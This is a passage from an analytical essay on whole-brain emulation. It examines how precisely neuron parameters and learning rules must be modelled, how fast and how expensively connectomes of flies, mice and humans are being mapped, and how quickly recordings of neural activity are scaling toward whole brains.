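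The results also give some support for leaving details out. A trained network contains no ion channels or dendrites, yet it predicts most of what the detailed neuron does. A brain model that used such a network in place of every neuron could still be an emulation at the level of spikes. This would be a problem if something else in the brain depends on what the network leaves out. For example, calcium inside dendrites helps determine how synapses change, so a network that predicts only voltage and spikes would lack a quantity required for learning.

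Engineers have more freedom than emulators, since they can replace a complicated neuron with several simple ones. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) tested networks on adding spoken digits and predicting text. Performance improved with more neurons, more connections, or more complicated neurons, but when total resources were fixed, the best network balanced all three. Complicated neurons can therefore help a machine use its resources efficiently, but an emulator has to reproduce whatever balance evolution arrived at.

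### One wiring diagram, many rhythms

Some of the best evidence on how precisely a circuit's parameters must be set comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. The neuroscientist Eve Marder has studied it for decades. Part of the ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order that repeats about every 1.5 seconds in the lobster. The neurons inhibit one another, and some fire as they rebound from inhibition.

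Biologists know this circuit's wiring well, but the wiring alone doesn't determine what the circuit does. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) point out that it produces many different patterns when researchers apply different neuromodulators, which act on its ion channels and synapses. A modeller with a map of the connections would therefore also need to know the chemical conditions to tell which pattern will occur.

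Prinz and colleagues then tested how precisely synapse strengths and neuron properties had to be set. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses, with five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations and compared the results with 15 features of the rhythm in recordings from 99 lobsters. About 20 percent of the models fired in the right order, and 452,516 of them, or 2.2 percent of all the models, matched all 15 features.

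The successful models had very little else in common. Every combination of the model neurons worked with some set of synapse strengths, and all but one of the synapses could take any strength in the range, including zero. The exception was the synapse from the LP neuron to the PY neuron, which was almost always weak in the successful models, as it is in the animal. A modeller who knows the rhythm can therefore infer very little about most of the parameters. Some models also had identical synapse strengths but very different rhythms, because their neurons had different ion channels, so even a perfect connectome that included the strength of every synapse would not be enough to predict this circuit's rhythm.

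A brain model may need to capture neurons' own properties more accurately than their synapses. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, built 100 versions of the circuit that had similar rhythms but different parameters. They changed the conductances at random by up to 100 percent and counted how often the rhythm survived. In all 100 versions, changes to the ion channels disrupted the rhythm more than changes to the synapses. They altered 27 channel conductances at a time but only seven synapses, so the result doesn't mean that a typical channel matters more than a typical synapse. But it is a problem for models that rely on wiring maps, because those maps leave out the ion channels.

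The parameter values still matter. Almost 98 percent of the combinations failed, and the ones that worked depended on a balance between several parameters. Suppose a rhythm needs two conductances whose product is 100. One animal has values of 1 and 100, another has 100 and 1, and both are healthy. A modeller who averages them gets 50.5 and 50.5, whose product is about 2,550, and the model fails. This could be a problem for attempts to build a generic brain by pooling measurements from many individuals, which is how Schons expects the first emulations to be made.

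Real animals may vary less than the models did. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to question whether nature builds circuits from such different parameters. In *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, Marder (2018) puts the measured variation at two- to sixfold for many important parameters, whereas the synapses in the 2004 models varied a hundredfold. She also reports that extreme conditions, such as heat or a change in acidity, can make the rhythm break down and expose hidden differences between crabs. A model that matches an animal under normal conditions may therefore have the wrong parameters, and researchers need to disturb both to find out.

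### Signals outside the wiring map

Neurons also influence one another in ways that a standard map of chemical synapses leaves out. At a gap junction, protein channels join two cells and current flows between them. The current is easy to model, since it is the conductance multiplied by the difference in voltage, but the junctions are small and easy to miss in electron microscope images. In the pyloric circuit, gap junctions link the neurons that set the circuit's rhythm so closely that Prinz and colleagues treated those neurons as a single cell.

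Neuropeptides are short chains of amino acids that neurons release, often away from synapses. They spread through the fluid between cells and can act for minutes on any neuron with the right receptor, even if no synapse connects it to the neuron that released them. In the worm, researchers have measured signals that the wiring diagram didn't predict. To include neuropeptides, a modeller has to know which cells release each one, which cells have its receptor, and how much is present at a given moment. Zanichelli and colleagues write that brains use hundreds of neuromodulatory signals and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them.

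Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells, and in humans they are about as numerous as neurons. Some wrap nerve fibres in insulation that speeds up spikes. Others clear used chemicals from synapses and absorb the potassium that active neurons release. Glia also respond to neural activity and help remove synapses, so a model that has to run for weeks may need separate equations for them, rather than the few constants that would be enough if they only kept conditions steady.

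Nobody has established how much each of these features matters to a faithful emulation, and some may matter more than others. A model of a quick reflex could treat the level of a slow-acting neuropeptide as fixed, but a model of hunger or sleep probably couldn't.

### The rules of learning

Everything so far concerns what a brain does from moment to moment. Learning requires another set of rules, for how the synapses themselves change. One can write the two as

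dx/dt = f(x, w, input)

dw/dt = h(x, w, chemistry)

where x stands for the voltages and other quantities that change quickly, and w for the strengths of the synapses. Most brain models specify f and set h to zero. Their synapses are then exactly the same at the end of a day as at the beginning, and anything that happened during the day can survive only in x. That is enough for holding a phone number in mind, since loops of neurons can keep a pattern of activity going for a while. Once the activity stops, no trace is left.

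Henry Molaison's case gives some idea of how a brain model with fixed synapses would behave. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus, a region needed for forming new memories, from both sides of his brain. He could still hold a conversation but soon forgot it. Yet he got better at tracing shapes in a mirror over several days of practice, so some of his synapses were still changing. A model with fixed synapses couldn't learn even a skill like this.

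Biologists have a fairly good description of changes that last up to a few seconds. A common model gives each synapse a stock of resources that runs down with use and then recovers, and it fits laboratory data well. For lasting changes, a popular rule depends on the timing of spikes. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the synapse strengthens by

Δw = A·e^(−Δt/τ)

where Δt is the gap between the spikes, A is the largest possible change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows. With A at 1 percent and τ at 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds strengthens the synapse by about 0.6 percent. If the order is reversed, the synapse weakens. Zanichelli and colleagues note that this simple rule fails to capture the effects of bursts and of how often the neurons fire. Later versions add interactions among several spikes, or track the flow of calcium that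 drives the change.

Measuring the real rule is difficult because the changes take hours or days, and the available methods either can't run that long or destroy the tissue. The best way to measure a synapse's strength is to attach fine glass pipettes to the cells, but the cells usually deteriorate within minutes or hours. Electron microscopy can't follow a synapse over time because it requires dead tissue. Slices of brain in a dish last longer, but the conditions are artificial, so a rule that fits a laboratory pattern of stimulation may not hold for natural activity. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an experiment showing that a synapse's size predicts its strength, which helps with reading w from a map but doesn't reveal h.

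Small mistakes in h are also more dangerous than small mistakes in f. In an integrate-and-fire neuron, the leak removes an error in voltage within a fraction of a second, but an error in a learning rule can accumulate. If a rule strengthens a synapse by 0.01 percent too much every second, the synapse will be more than 5,000 times too strong after a day. Real brains have mechanisms that prevent such runaway growth, so a modeller has to get those right as well.

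Some drugs can impair learning while leaving a person able to think. Someone who has taken a benzodiazepine, a common type of sedative, may talk sensibly but remember little of the conversation the next day. The brain's wiring hasn't changed, and its moment-to-moment dynamics still work well enough for conversation, but the drug has kept it from forming memories normally. An emulation with a slightly wrong learning rule might have a similar problem, and a test lasting a few minutes would not detect it. Neuroscientists don't fully agree on which structures hold long-term memories, which makes it harder to decide what h should include.

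### How much can go wrong before behaviour fails?

Brains tolerate a great deal of damage. Many people recover the ability to think and speak after losing a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery. Many children who have an entire cerebral hemisphere removed to treat severe epilepsy go on to walk, talk and attend school. Behaviour can't depend on getting every neuron right if people can do without so many of them. Marder's crabs also keep their rhythm through large changes in temperature, which alter all the ion channels at once.

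One reason to expect a brain model to tolerate some error in individual neurons is that independent errors mostly cancel when averaged. For example, if a movement depends on the average activity of 10,000 neurons, and a model gets each neuron's activity wrong by about 10 percent, independent errors would make the average wrong by only about 0.1 percent (10 percent divided by the square root of 10,000).

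But the errors in a brain model often won't be independent. If the equation for one type of neuron is wrong, it is wrong for every neuron of that type, and averaging over more of them doesn't shrink a shared error of 10 percent. A bad model is therefore more like a drugged brain than an injured one. A general anaesthetic acts on certain channels and receptors across the brain, and it stops behaviour without removing any neurons. Even a small stroke can take away a person's speech if it damages the wrong place. And recovery from injury relies on plasticity, so it isn't evidence that a model with fixed synapses would cope with similar damage.

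This evidence suggests to me that modellers should worry least about random errors in individual cells and most about errors shared by a whole cell type or built into a learning rule.

Zanichelli and colleagues want to determine which details matter in worms, fish and flies by adding molecular data to the wiring and activity recorded from each animal. Once a brain has been sliced, researchers cannot go back to measure a molecule they did not record.

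## How fast is the wiring of brains being mapped?

Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of worms and fruit flies, and small pieces of larger brains. The largest finished map covers about 166,000 neurons in a male fruit fly, and a human brain has about half a million times as many. Mapping has become far cheaper per neuron since the first complete map in 1986. In mammals, most of the remaining cost is paying people to correct software's mistakes.

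### From tissue to wiring diagram

After preserving a brain chemically, technicians stain its membranes with heavy metals to make them visible under an electron microscope, then harden the tissue in resin. A machine cuts the block into thin sections or shaves it away layer by layer, and the microscope photographs each surface. The finest nerve fibres are so thin that each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) must be no more than a few tens of nanometres wide, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). Ordinary light microscopes can't resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometres.

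Software then aligns the images, which is difficult when sections have stretched, torn or gone missing. RedState's *Scientists Map the Male Fruit Fly Brain* (2026), a political news site's summary of the journal article, reports that the male fly team cut the nervous system into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for more than a year. The pieces didn't fit back together perfectly, so the team used a generative AI model to make the tissue look seamless, Michał Januszewski of Google Research says in IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. This makes the later steps easier, though a mistake at a seam could join the wrong fibres.

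Next, a neural network traces the neurons by predicting which voxels belong to the same cell. It makes two kinds of mistake, which *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* calls false splits and false merges. A false split cuts a branch off its neuron in the map, along with every synapse on that branch. A false merge attaches a branch to the wrong neuron, which adds connections that don't exist in the brain.

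Proofreaders rarely correct all of these mistakes. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes how neurobiologists, dedicated proofreading teams and citizen scientists corrected a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord. They extended the pieces that contained a cell nucleus, then worked on leftover fragments with more than 100 outgoing connections. Smaller fragments had lower priority, so a "complete" connectome can still contain unattached fragments.

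News reports about brain mapping often don't distinguish between scanning, tracing and proofreading. Scanning produces only images. Tracing divides the images into provisional neurons, and proofreading corrects the tracing so that it can be trusted. Schons writes that maps are generally unusable for modelling a brain until they have been proofread.

### The maps so far

The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, was made almost entirely by hand. Gerry Rubin, a senior author on the male fly study, was a graduate student at the laboratory that produced it. He told IBTimes Australia that when he arrived in 1971, his colleagues had bought a giant computer to trace the neurons. After about two years they realised it was nowhere near powerful enough, so they printed the images and circled neurons with coloured markers. The work took 16 years, according to *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed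 up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026). The map combined data from several worms. Researchers have since mapped individual worms, and Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete worm datasets.

| Sample | Published | Neurons | Synapses | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | about 6,200 | traced and checked by hand |
| Female fly, brain (FlyWire) | 2024 | about 140,000 | about 50 million | proofread |
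| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | preprint 2025, journal 2026 | about 166,000 | about 125 million | proofread |
| Larval zebrafish, whole brain | in progress | about 100,000 | no final count | scanned and traced, proofreading under way |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | 2025 | about 120,000 | 523 million, detected by software | scanned and traced, about 1,500 cells proofread |
| Human temporal cortex, about 1 mm³ | 2024 | about 16,000 | about 150 million, detected by software | scanned and traced, 104 neurons proofread |

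The male fly map first appeared in October 2025 in a preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, by Berg, Beckett and colleagues. The journal *Cell* published it on 3 September 2026, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. It has more neurons than the FlyWire map partly because it includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

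Synapse counts are harder to compare. ilSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* gives about 125 million for the male fly, whereas The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* gives more than 300 million. The smaller figure may cover only connections between proofread neurons, since RedState describes its 124.2 million connections as proofread. Totals for the same wiring can also differ greatly depending on whether a project counts release sites or receiving sites, because one release site on a fly neuron usually faces several receiving cells. *Autoproof* (2025) used software to reattach loose fragments in the male fly and recovered 309,000 release sites but 2.4 million receiving sites.

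The larval zebrafish will probably be the first vertebrate with a finished whole-brain connectome. Several groups have scanned its brain, and Schons reported that one team expected to finish its map in 2026. Januszewski and Rieger list the fish's brain among those that Google and its partners have "mapped". But in September 2026 Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* still described mapping it as a near-term aim, so "mapped" probably doesn't mean fully proofread.

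The mouse sample comes from MICrONS, a US project that also recorded activity in the same tissue. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that proofreaders had made 1,046,656 corrections by 16 September 2024, and that some cells were much more complete than others. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that these corrections produced only about 1,500 proofread cells. That is roughly 700 corrections per cell, and about 99 percent of the neurons in the sample had still not been proofread. The team also had to reconstruct parts of the block separately because some sections had been lost.

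The human sample is about a millionth of a brain, and proofreaders have finished fewer than one in a hundred of its neurons.

Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at the resolution needed to see its synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe microscopes that have imaged entire mouse brains very quickly, but at a lower resolution. Januszewski and Rieger wrote in April 2026 that reconstructing whole mammalian brains remained "far out of reach".

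### How much work is proofreading?

Schons writes that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron, but 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches. The fly figure is consistent with the male fly project, where Berg and colleagues estimate that proofreading took about 44 person-years, or 32 minutes per neuron if a person works 2,000 hours a year.

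The same methods won't scale to the mouse brain. Each mouse neuron takes about 100 times as long to map as a fly neuron, and the mouse has 500 times as many neurons, so the total work is about 50,000 times as great. The effort rises much faster than the number of neurons, which is an example of the complexity brake that Allen and Greaves described.

Proofreading a mouse brain's 70 million neurons at 40 hours each would take 1.4 million person-years. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the research charity Wellcome on mapping a mouse brain, gives a much lower estimate of about 100,000 person-years, or just under three hours per neuron. Even that much manual work would be unaffordable. The two estimates probably assume different standards of completeness, since a proofreader can correct a neuron's main branches far faster than all of its smallest ones.

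### Replacing proofreaders with software

PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google Research developed with the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, is designed to reduce this labour. It first identifies short pieces of nerve fibre, then looks for ways to join them. A neural network scores how plausible the shape of each resulting neuron is. It was trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. The system rejects joins that would produce an unlikely neuron, so proofreaders have fewer errors to correct.

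*Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER* measured the method's errors in tracing axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, in a sample of mouse cortex. It found about a tenth as many as with the best earlier method. The paper also estimates that proofreading a whole mouse brain would go up to 84 times faster than earlier projections. That estimate is extrapolated from the one sample, since nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain in the detail this requires.

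Two rough calculations give similar figures for the labour this would take. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain of 440 cubic millimetres would take about 6.5 million hours, or 3,300 person-years. Januszewski and Rieger report that training PATHFINDER partly on artificial neuron shapes reduced its errors by 4.4 percent, which they say would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If labour is proportional to errors, proofreading the whole brain would take 157/0.044, or about 3,600 person-years.

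The two results agree well, though both probably rest on the same measurements. They are about one-thirtieth of Wellcome's estimate. An 84-fold saving would imply that the developers started from about 300,000 person-years, three times Wellcome's figure. The saving is large, but its size depends on the estimate of manual proofreading one starts from.

Software has already replaced some human work on a finished map. The *Autoproof* team trained a model on proofreaders' decisions from the male fly and found it could make 90 percent of the useful merges with 20 percent of the effort. They then ran it on a million loose fragments that nobody had examined, and it proposed about 200,000 merges accurate enough to accept without human review. These raised the share of connections assigned to neurons by only 1.3 percentage points, because most of the remaining fragments were small.

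Such models need many examples of human judgement. Brown, Farkas and colleagues released 716,485 expert-labelled proofreading decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue in *ConnectomeBench2* (2026). In June 2026, a year after PATHFINDER appeared, they still described proofreading as the rate-limiting step.

### Making neurons easier to see

Expansion microscopy lets researchers replace electron microscopes with cheaper and faster light microscopes. Technicians fill the tissue with a gel that swells in water, similar to the absorbent material in nappies. The gel pulls the tissue's molecules apart while roughly preserving their arrangement, so a light microscope can distinguish structures that were previously too close together.

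*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* describes a version called LICONN, which expands the tissue about 16 times in each direction. In principle, a microscope that resolves 200 nanometres can then distinguish details about 12 nanometres apart in the original tissue. The LICONN team traced fine axons and the tiny spines on dendrites, and they could label particular molecules in the same sample, which would supply some of the chemical information that electron microscope images lack. But they reconstructed only about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, or one part in 440,000 of a mouse brain.

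E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation in California, wants to make neurons easier to trace by giving them different labels. Its method, PRISM, uses harmless viruses to carry genes for 18 protein tags into the brain of a living mouse. Each neuron receives a random selection of the viruses and makes the corresponding tags. Researchers later expand the tissue and apply antibodies that light up one tag after another. The presence or absence of each tag gives every labelled neuron a barcode that runs along all its branches, and software can use it to decide whether two fragments belong to the same neuron.

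Eighteen tags allow 2^18, or 262,144, different barcodes. A mouse has about 270 times as many neurons, so many would share a barcode even if all the combinations were equally common. The software mainly has to distinguish a neuron from its neighbours, which limits the problem, but shared barcodes matter more when it has to match fragments that are far apart.

Park and colleagues report that PRISM increased the average distance that software could trace before making an error by a factor of eight. This greatly improves the chance of tracing a long fibre correctly. If errors occur at random, that chance is e^(−d/L), where d is the fibre's length and L is the average distance between errors. For a fibre four times as long as L, the chance is only 2 percent. If L becomes eight times longer, the chance of tracing the same fibre correctly rises to 61 percent.

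However, Park and colleagues compared PRISM only with light microscopy that used a single fluorescent label, not with PATHFINDER or electron microscopy, and their preprint had not passed peer review. They also traced only the sparse minority of neurons that the viruses had labelled, in about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of tissue. Perhaps the most useful result for large brains was that barcodes let them reconnect fibres across gaps of up to hundreds of microns, so lost sections like those in MICrONS would do much less damage.

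### The price of a mouse

Wellcome's report estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading would cost $7–21 billion, according to Schons. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adds about $800 million for aligning and tracing the images. On these estimates, proofreading makes up about 90 percent or more of the cost. Wellcome's plan called for 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

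Schons now thinks a mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million by combining expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER, though nobody has yet done this. Later in the same essay, he estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the "low hundreds of millions", and that further ones would cost tens of millions once the microscopes are paid for.

PATHFINDER alone would not bring the cost down to $100 million. Wellcome's figures imply that a person-year of proofreading costs $70,000 to $210,000, so 3,600 person-years would cost between $250 million and $760 million, excluding imaging. The projection therefore depends on further automation of proofreading as well as cheaper imaging. Payne claims that expanding the tissue and imaging it with light microscopes could cut imaging costs to a tenth, but he leads E11 Bio and was seeking partners for its method.

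Payne predicted in December 2024 that a mouse connectome could be ready within five years. E11 Bio planned to increase the volume it imaged about tenfold each year. Going from the hundredth of a cubic millimetre it had imaged to a whole mouse brain requires a 44,000-fold increase, which would take between four and five years at that rate. Payne also expected to release the first preprint in early 2025, but it appeared at the end of September.

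Public funders have set slower targets. The US National Institutes of Health launched the BRAIN CONNECTS programme in 2023. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain (about 15 cubic millimetres, or 15 times the MICrONS sample) by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. Wellcome recommended aiming for a whole mouse connectome in 10 to 15 years, or between 2033 and 2038 counting from 2023.

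### From a mouse to a human

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or about $5 million in total. Zanichelli and colleagues put recent larval zebrafish projects at about $100 per neuron, including preparation, imaging and proofreading. Schons gives a similar figure for fruit flies, but about $1,000 per neuron in rodents for proofreading alone. (That would make a whole mouse $70 billion, well above Wellcome's range, so the rodent figure must assume more thorough work.)

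At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. At one cent per neuron it would cost $860 million, so Schons names one cent as the price at which a human connectome becomes a billion-dollar project. For a mouse, that price is $10 per neuron.

The cost per neuron fell 165-fold between the first worm and the recent small-animal projects, or by half about every five years. At that rate, a 10,000-fold fall from $100 to one cent would take about 70 years, and longer if it started from the higher cost of a mammalian neuron. But the past trend is a poor guide, because the first map was traced with coloured markers and the recent ones by neural networks. If Payne's hundredfold reduction in five years came true, the cost would halve every nine months. Any date for a human connectome therefore depends mainly on whether proofreading becomes nearly automatic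 for mammalian brains.

Even with perfect tracing software, people would still have to prepare the tissue, image it and handle the data. Wellcome's plan for a mouse brain requires 100 microscope-years of imaging. A human brain has between 2,300 and 3,400 times the volume, so at the same speed it would take at least 230,000 microscope-years, or 23,000 electron microscopes running for a decade. Schons extrapolates that a first human connectome would cost roughly $100 billion, about a thousand times as much as the mouse, even with software doing most of the proofreading.

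The amount of data depends on the resolution of the images. With voxels 10 nanometres wide, at one byte per voxel, images of a mouse brain take up about 440 petabytes and those of a human brain at least one zettabyte (a billion terabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about twice as much, with one exabyte (a million terabytes) for the mouse and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for the human. Payne reports that storing the raw images of a single mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. AI-based compression has shrunk such images by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce the data for a human brain to about 20 exabytes. Projects could also process the images as they arrive and discard most of them, but then nobody could check the originals for something the software had missed.

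Expansion would also make a whole brain hard to handle. The LICONN sample grew about 3,700-fold in volume. A mouse brain expanded by the same amount would take up 1.6 litres, slightly more than an unexpanded human brain, and a human brain would become four or five cubic metres of fragile gel. Technicians would have to cut, stain and image all of it without losing track of fibres thinner than a thousandth of a millimetre. Barcodes would help them recover from lost pieces, but in PRISM the viruses have to enter the brain while it is alive, so a human donor would need gene transfer throughout the brain before death.

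## How fast are recordings of brain activity growing?

By one measure, the best recordings of brain activity collect about a hundred times as much data per second as they did in 2008. That is still far too little to capture a whole mammalian brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found no recording of more than 90 percent of the neurons at once, even in small animals. Modellers need such recordings to set the model parameters that a wiring map leaves out.

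### Electrodes, calcium imaging and voltage imaging

An electrode is a metal contact that picks up the small voltage changes around a neuron when it spikes. Neuropixels probes, a common modern design, are thin silicon needles with hundreds or thousands of contacts along their length. According to *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026), each contact picks up several neurons and each spike usually reaches several contacts. Software then has to work out which neuron produced each spike, which is called spike sorting. More than one answer can fit the same voltages, so people still check much of the result by hand.

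Electrodes time spikes to within a millisecond and can record for days or weeks in a moving animal. But they can reliably tell neurons apart only within about 50 microns, according to *Emerging Penetrating Neural Electrodes*, so a probe samples just a thin column of tissue.

Calcium imaging covers far more cells. Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes, so researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows more brightly when calcium binds to it, then film them through a microscope. But the glow fades much more slowly than a spike, so several spikes in quick succession blur into one flash. Scanning a larger volume also takes longer, so the microscope records each neuron less often. *FACED 2.0 enables large-scale voltage and calcium imaging in vivo* recorded 14,005 neurons through the full depth of a mouse's visual cortex, but imaged each one only 2.7 times per second.

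Voltage imaging uses proteins whose brightness follows the voltage across the cell's membrane, so it can show single spikes. The camera has to take hundreds of images per second, which leaves little time to collect light for each one, and the signals are weaker than in calcium imaging. Recordings therefore tend to be short. *Voltage imaging in zebrafish using high-speed light-sheet microscopy* (Böhm, Wang and Kawashima, 2026) points out, though, that voltage imaging is the only practical way to record spikes from many neurons in larval zebrafish, because researchers can't insert arrays of electrodes into them.

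Both kinds of imaging usually require the animal's head to stay still. A mouse can run on a ball in front of a virtual landscape, or carry a small microscope on its head, but both conditions differ from its normal life. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its own width every second, and the software has to track every cell as the body bends. Bright light also harms the animal. A typical worm experiment lasts 5 to 15 minutes, and repeated sessions add up to only a few hours of the worm's two-week life.

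### The current records

The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with sampling rates from *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) and, for the mouse calcium recordings, from Schons.

| Animal and method | Neurons recorded at once | Share of all neurons | Readings per neuron per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, calcium imaging | about 150 | about 50% | 1.7 |
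| Larval zebrafish, calcium imaging | about 80,000 | about 80% | 0.8 |
| Mouse, calcium imaging | about 1 million | about 1.4% | 20 (probably too high) |
| Mouse, electrodes | up to several thousand | about 0.01% | 10,000 or more |

Sources disagree about what share of a worm's neurons researchers have recorded while it moves. Schons says the share is less than a third, and that researchers have recorded half the neurons only in immobilised worms. But Zanichelli and colleagues describe recordings of about 150 head neurons, or half the total, in some 60 freely moving worms.

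The million mouse neurons are all in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease* reports that the recorded volume was 5.4 by 6 millimetres across but only 0.5 millimetres deep. In humans, researchers record single neurons only in clinical settings, and only in tiny volumes.

Voltage imaging has improved most recently. By 2025 it was approaching tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish, up from hundreds in 2008. *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) reports recordings from neurons throughout the brain. These recordings don't include every neuron, but researchers can now see spikes in distant regions at the same time.

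### A Moore's law for neurons

The best-known estimate comes from Stevenson and Kording (2011), *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*. They collected 56 studies from about five decades and found that the number of neurons recorded at once grew roughly exponentially, doubling every 7.4 ± 0.4 years. They compared this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

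Stevenson and Kording predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. The forecast was modest and came true comfortably. The electrode arrays of the time could already record about 250 neurons, and 15 years allows two doublings at Stevenson and Kording's doubling time. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, added a decade of newer studies and found that electrode recordings had grown faster than predicted, and optical recordings faster still.

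How much faster recordings are growing depends on the statistical method. Stevenson later revised his own estimate of the doubling time to six years. *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a post on the neuroscience blog xcorr, fitted the electrode data that Urai and colleagues had collected and got 4.5 years. When it allowed the growth rate itself to increase, it got a current doubling time of 3.6 years. Its method gave more weight to large recent recordings, whereas fitting a straight line to the logarithms treats all studies alike. Stevenson tried other models in response and got 4.5 to 5.6 years. For imaging, the post estimated just under two years, but the fit worked only with one setting fixed by hand, and the post warned that new data could change the numbers wildly.

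Models of brain activity improve more slowly than recordings grow. Stevenson and Kording predicted one neuron's spikes from the activity of the others, and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Each doubling therefore added about the same amount of accuracy, so exponential growth in recording would produce only linear gains in prediction over time. They expected even these gains to level off once a recording included most of a neuron's important inputs.

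### How far away is a whole brain?

Counting only neurons favors slow methods, because a microscope can record more cells by reading each one less often. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore multiply the number of neurons by the number of readings per neuron per second, counting at most 200 readings per second for any neuron. Without this cap, electrodes would score highly just because they sample voltages thousands of times per second, which they do partly to tell neurons apart. By this measure, the zebrafish recording in the table scores 64,000 readings per second (80,000 neurons × 0.8 readings per second), while an electrode recording of only 1,000 neurons scores 200,000.

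This measure has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. That is 6.6 doublings in 17 years, or one about every 2.6 years. Schons's figures give a similar result over a longer period. He compares five neurons at 200 readings per second in the 1980s with a million neurons at 20 readings per second today. That is a 20,000-fold increase (he mistakenly calls it thousandfold), or one doubling every 2.8 years for 40 years.

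Recording every neuron 200 times per second would require 14 billion readings per second in a mouse and 17.2 trillion in a human. The next table starts from Schons's figure of 20 million readings per second today and uses doubling times of 2.6 years, from the recent growth in data rate, and 7.4 years, from the original law.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Readings needed per second | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
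| Increase needed | 700-fold | 860,000-fold |
| Doublings | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Years, doubling every 2.6 years | 25 | 51 |
| Years, doubling every 7.4 years | 70 | 146 |

Urai and colleagues gave an even wider range for the mouse, from two decades to more than a century, and called it speculative.

The starting figure is probably too high. *Neurophotonic tools for microscopic measurements and manipulation* reports that light beads microscopy, the method used for the million-neuron recording, can measure 141 million voxels per second. At 20 readings per second, that leaves only seven voxels for each neuron and the tissue around it, which is very few for telling neighbouring cells apart. If the real rate was two readings per second, the gap is ten times larger, and closing it would take about 9 years longer on the faster trend and 25 years longer on the slower one.

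The target of 200 readings per second may also be too low, because it puts readings five milliseconds apart and a spike lasts only one or two. Marblestone and colleagues wanted 1,000 readings per second, partly because some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on the exact order of spikes. Meeting that target would add another 6 or 17 years.

### Heat, scattered light and damaged tissue

These extrapolations assume that engineers can keep improving the instruments at the same rate, but a living brain can tolerate only a limited amount of heat, light and hardware. Marblestone and colleagues worked out these limits for a mouse.

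They assumed that brain tissue can warm by about 2°C for hours without severe damage. Blood carries away about 38 milliwatts of heat per gram of brain for each degree of warming. A mouse's brain weighs half a gram, so the instruments can release about 40 milliwatts (38 × 0.5 × 2). They calculated that using the usual kind of laser microscope to excite the glowing proteins in every neuron would overheat the brain in all but very short experiments, unless chemists developed much more responsive proteins.

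The heat limit is less firm than it sounds. The FACED 2.0 researchers sent 140 milliwatts of laser light through their lens into an awake mouse. Marblestone and colleagues had said their figure was probably too low, because they ignored heat escaping from the brain's surface. But surface cooling helps least in the deep regions that researchers still have to reach.

Depth also limits optical recording, because brain tissue scatters visible and near-infrared light, typically after 25 to 200 microns. The fraction of light that travels a distance d without scattering is e^(−d/L), where L is the average distance between scattering events. If L is 200 microns, about 8 percent of the light reaches half a millimetre, roughly the depth of the million-neuron recording, without scattering. At two millimetres, the fraction is about one part in 22,000. Larval zebrafish are transparent, which is why researchers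 could image their whole brains so early, and why success in fish is weak evidence of how quickly imaging will extend through the mouse brain. Researchers could put tiny lenses and detectors inside the brain, but these would displace tissue.

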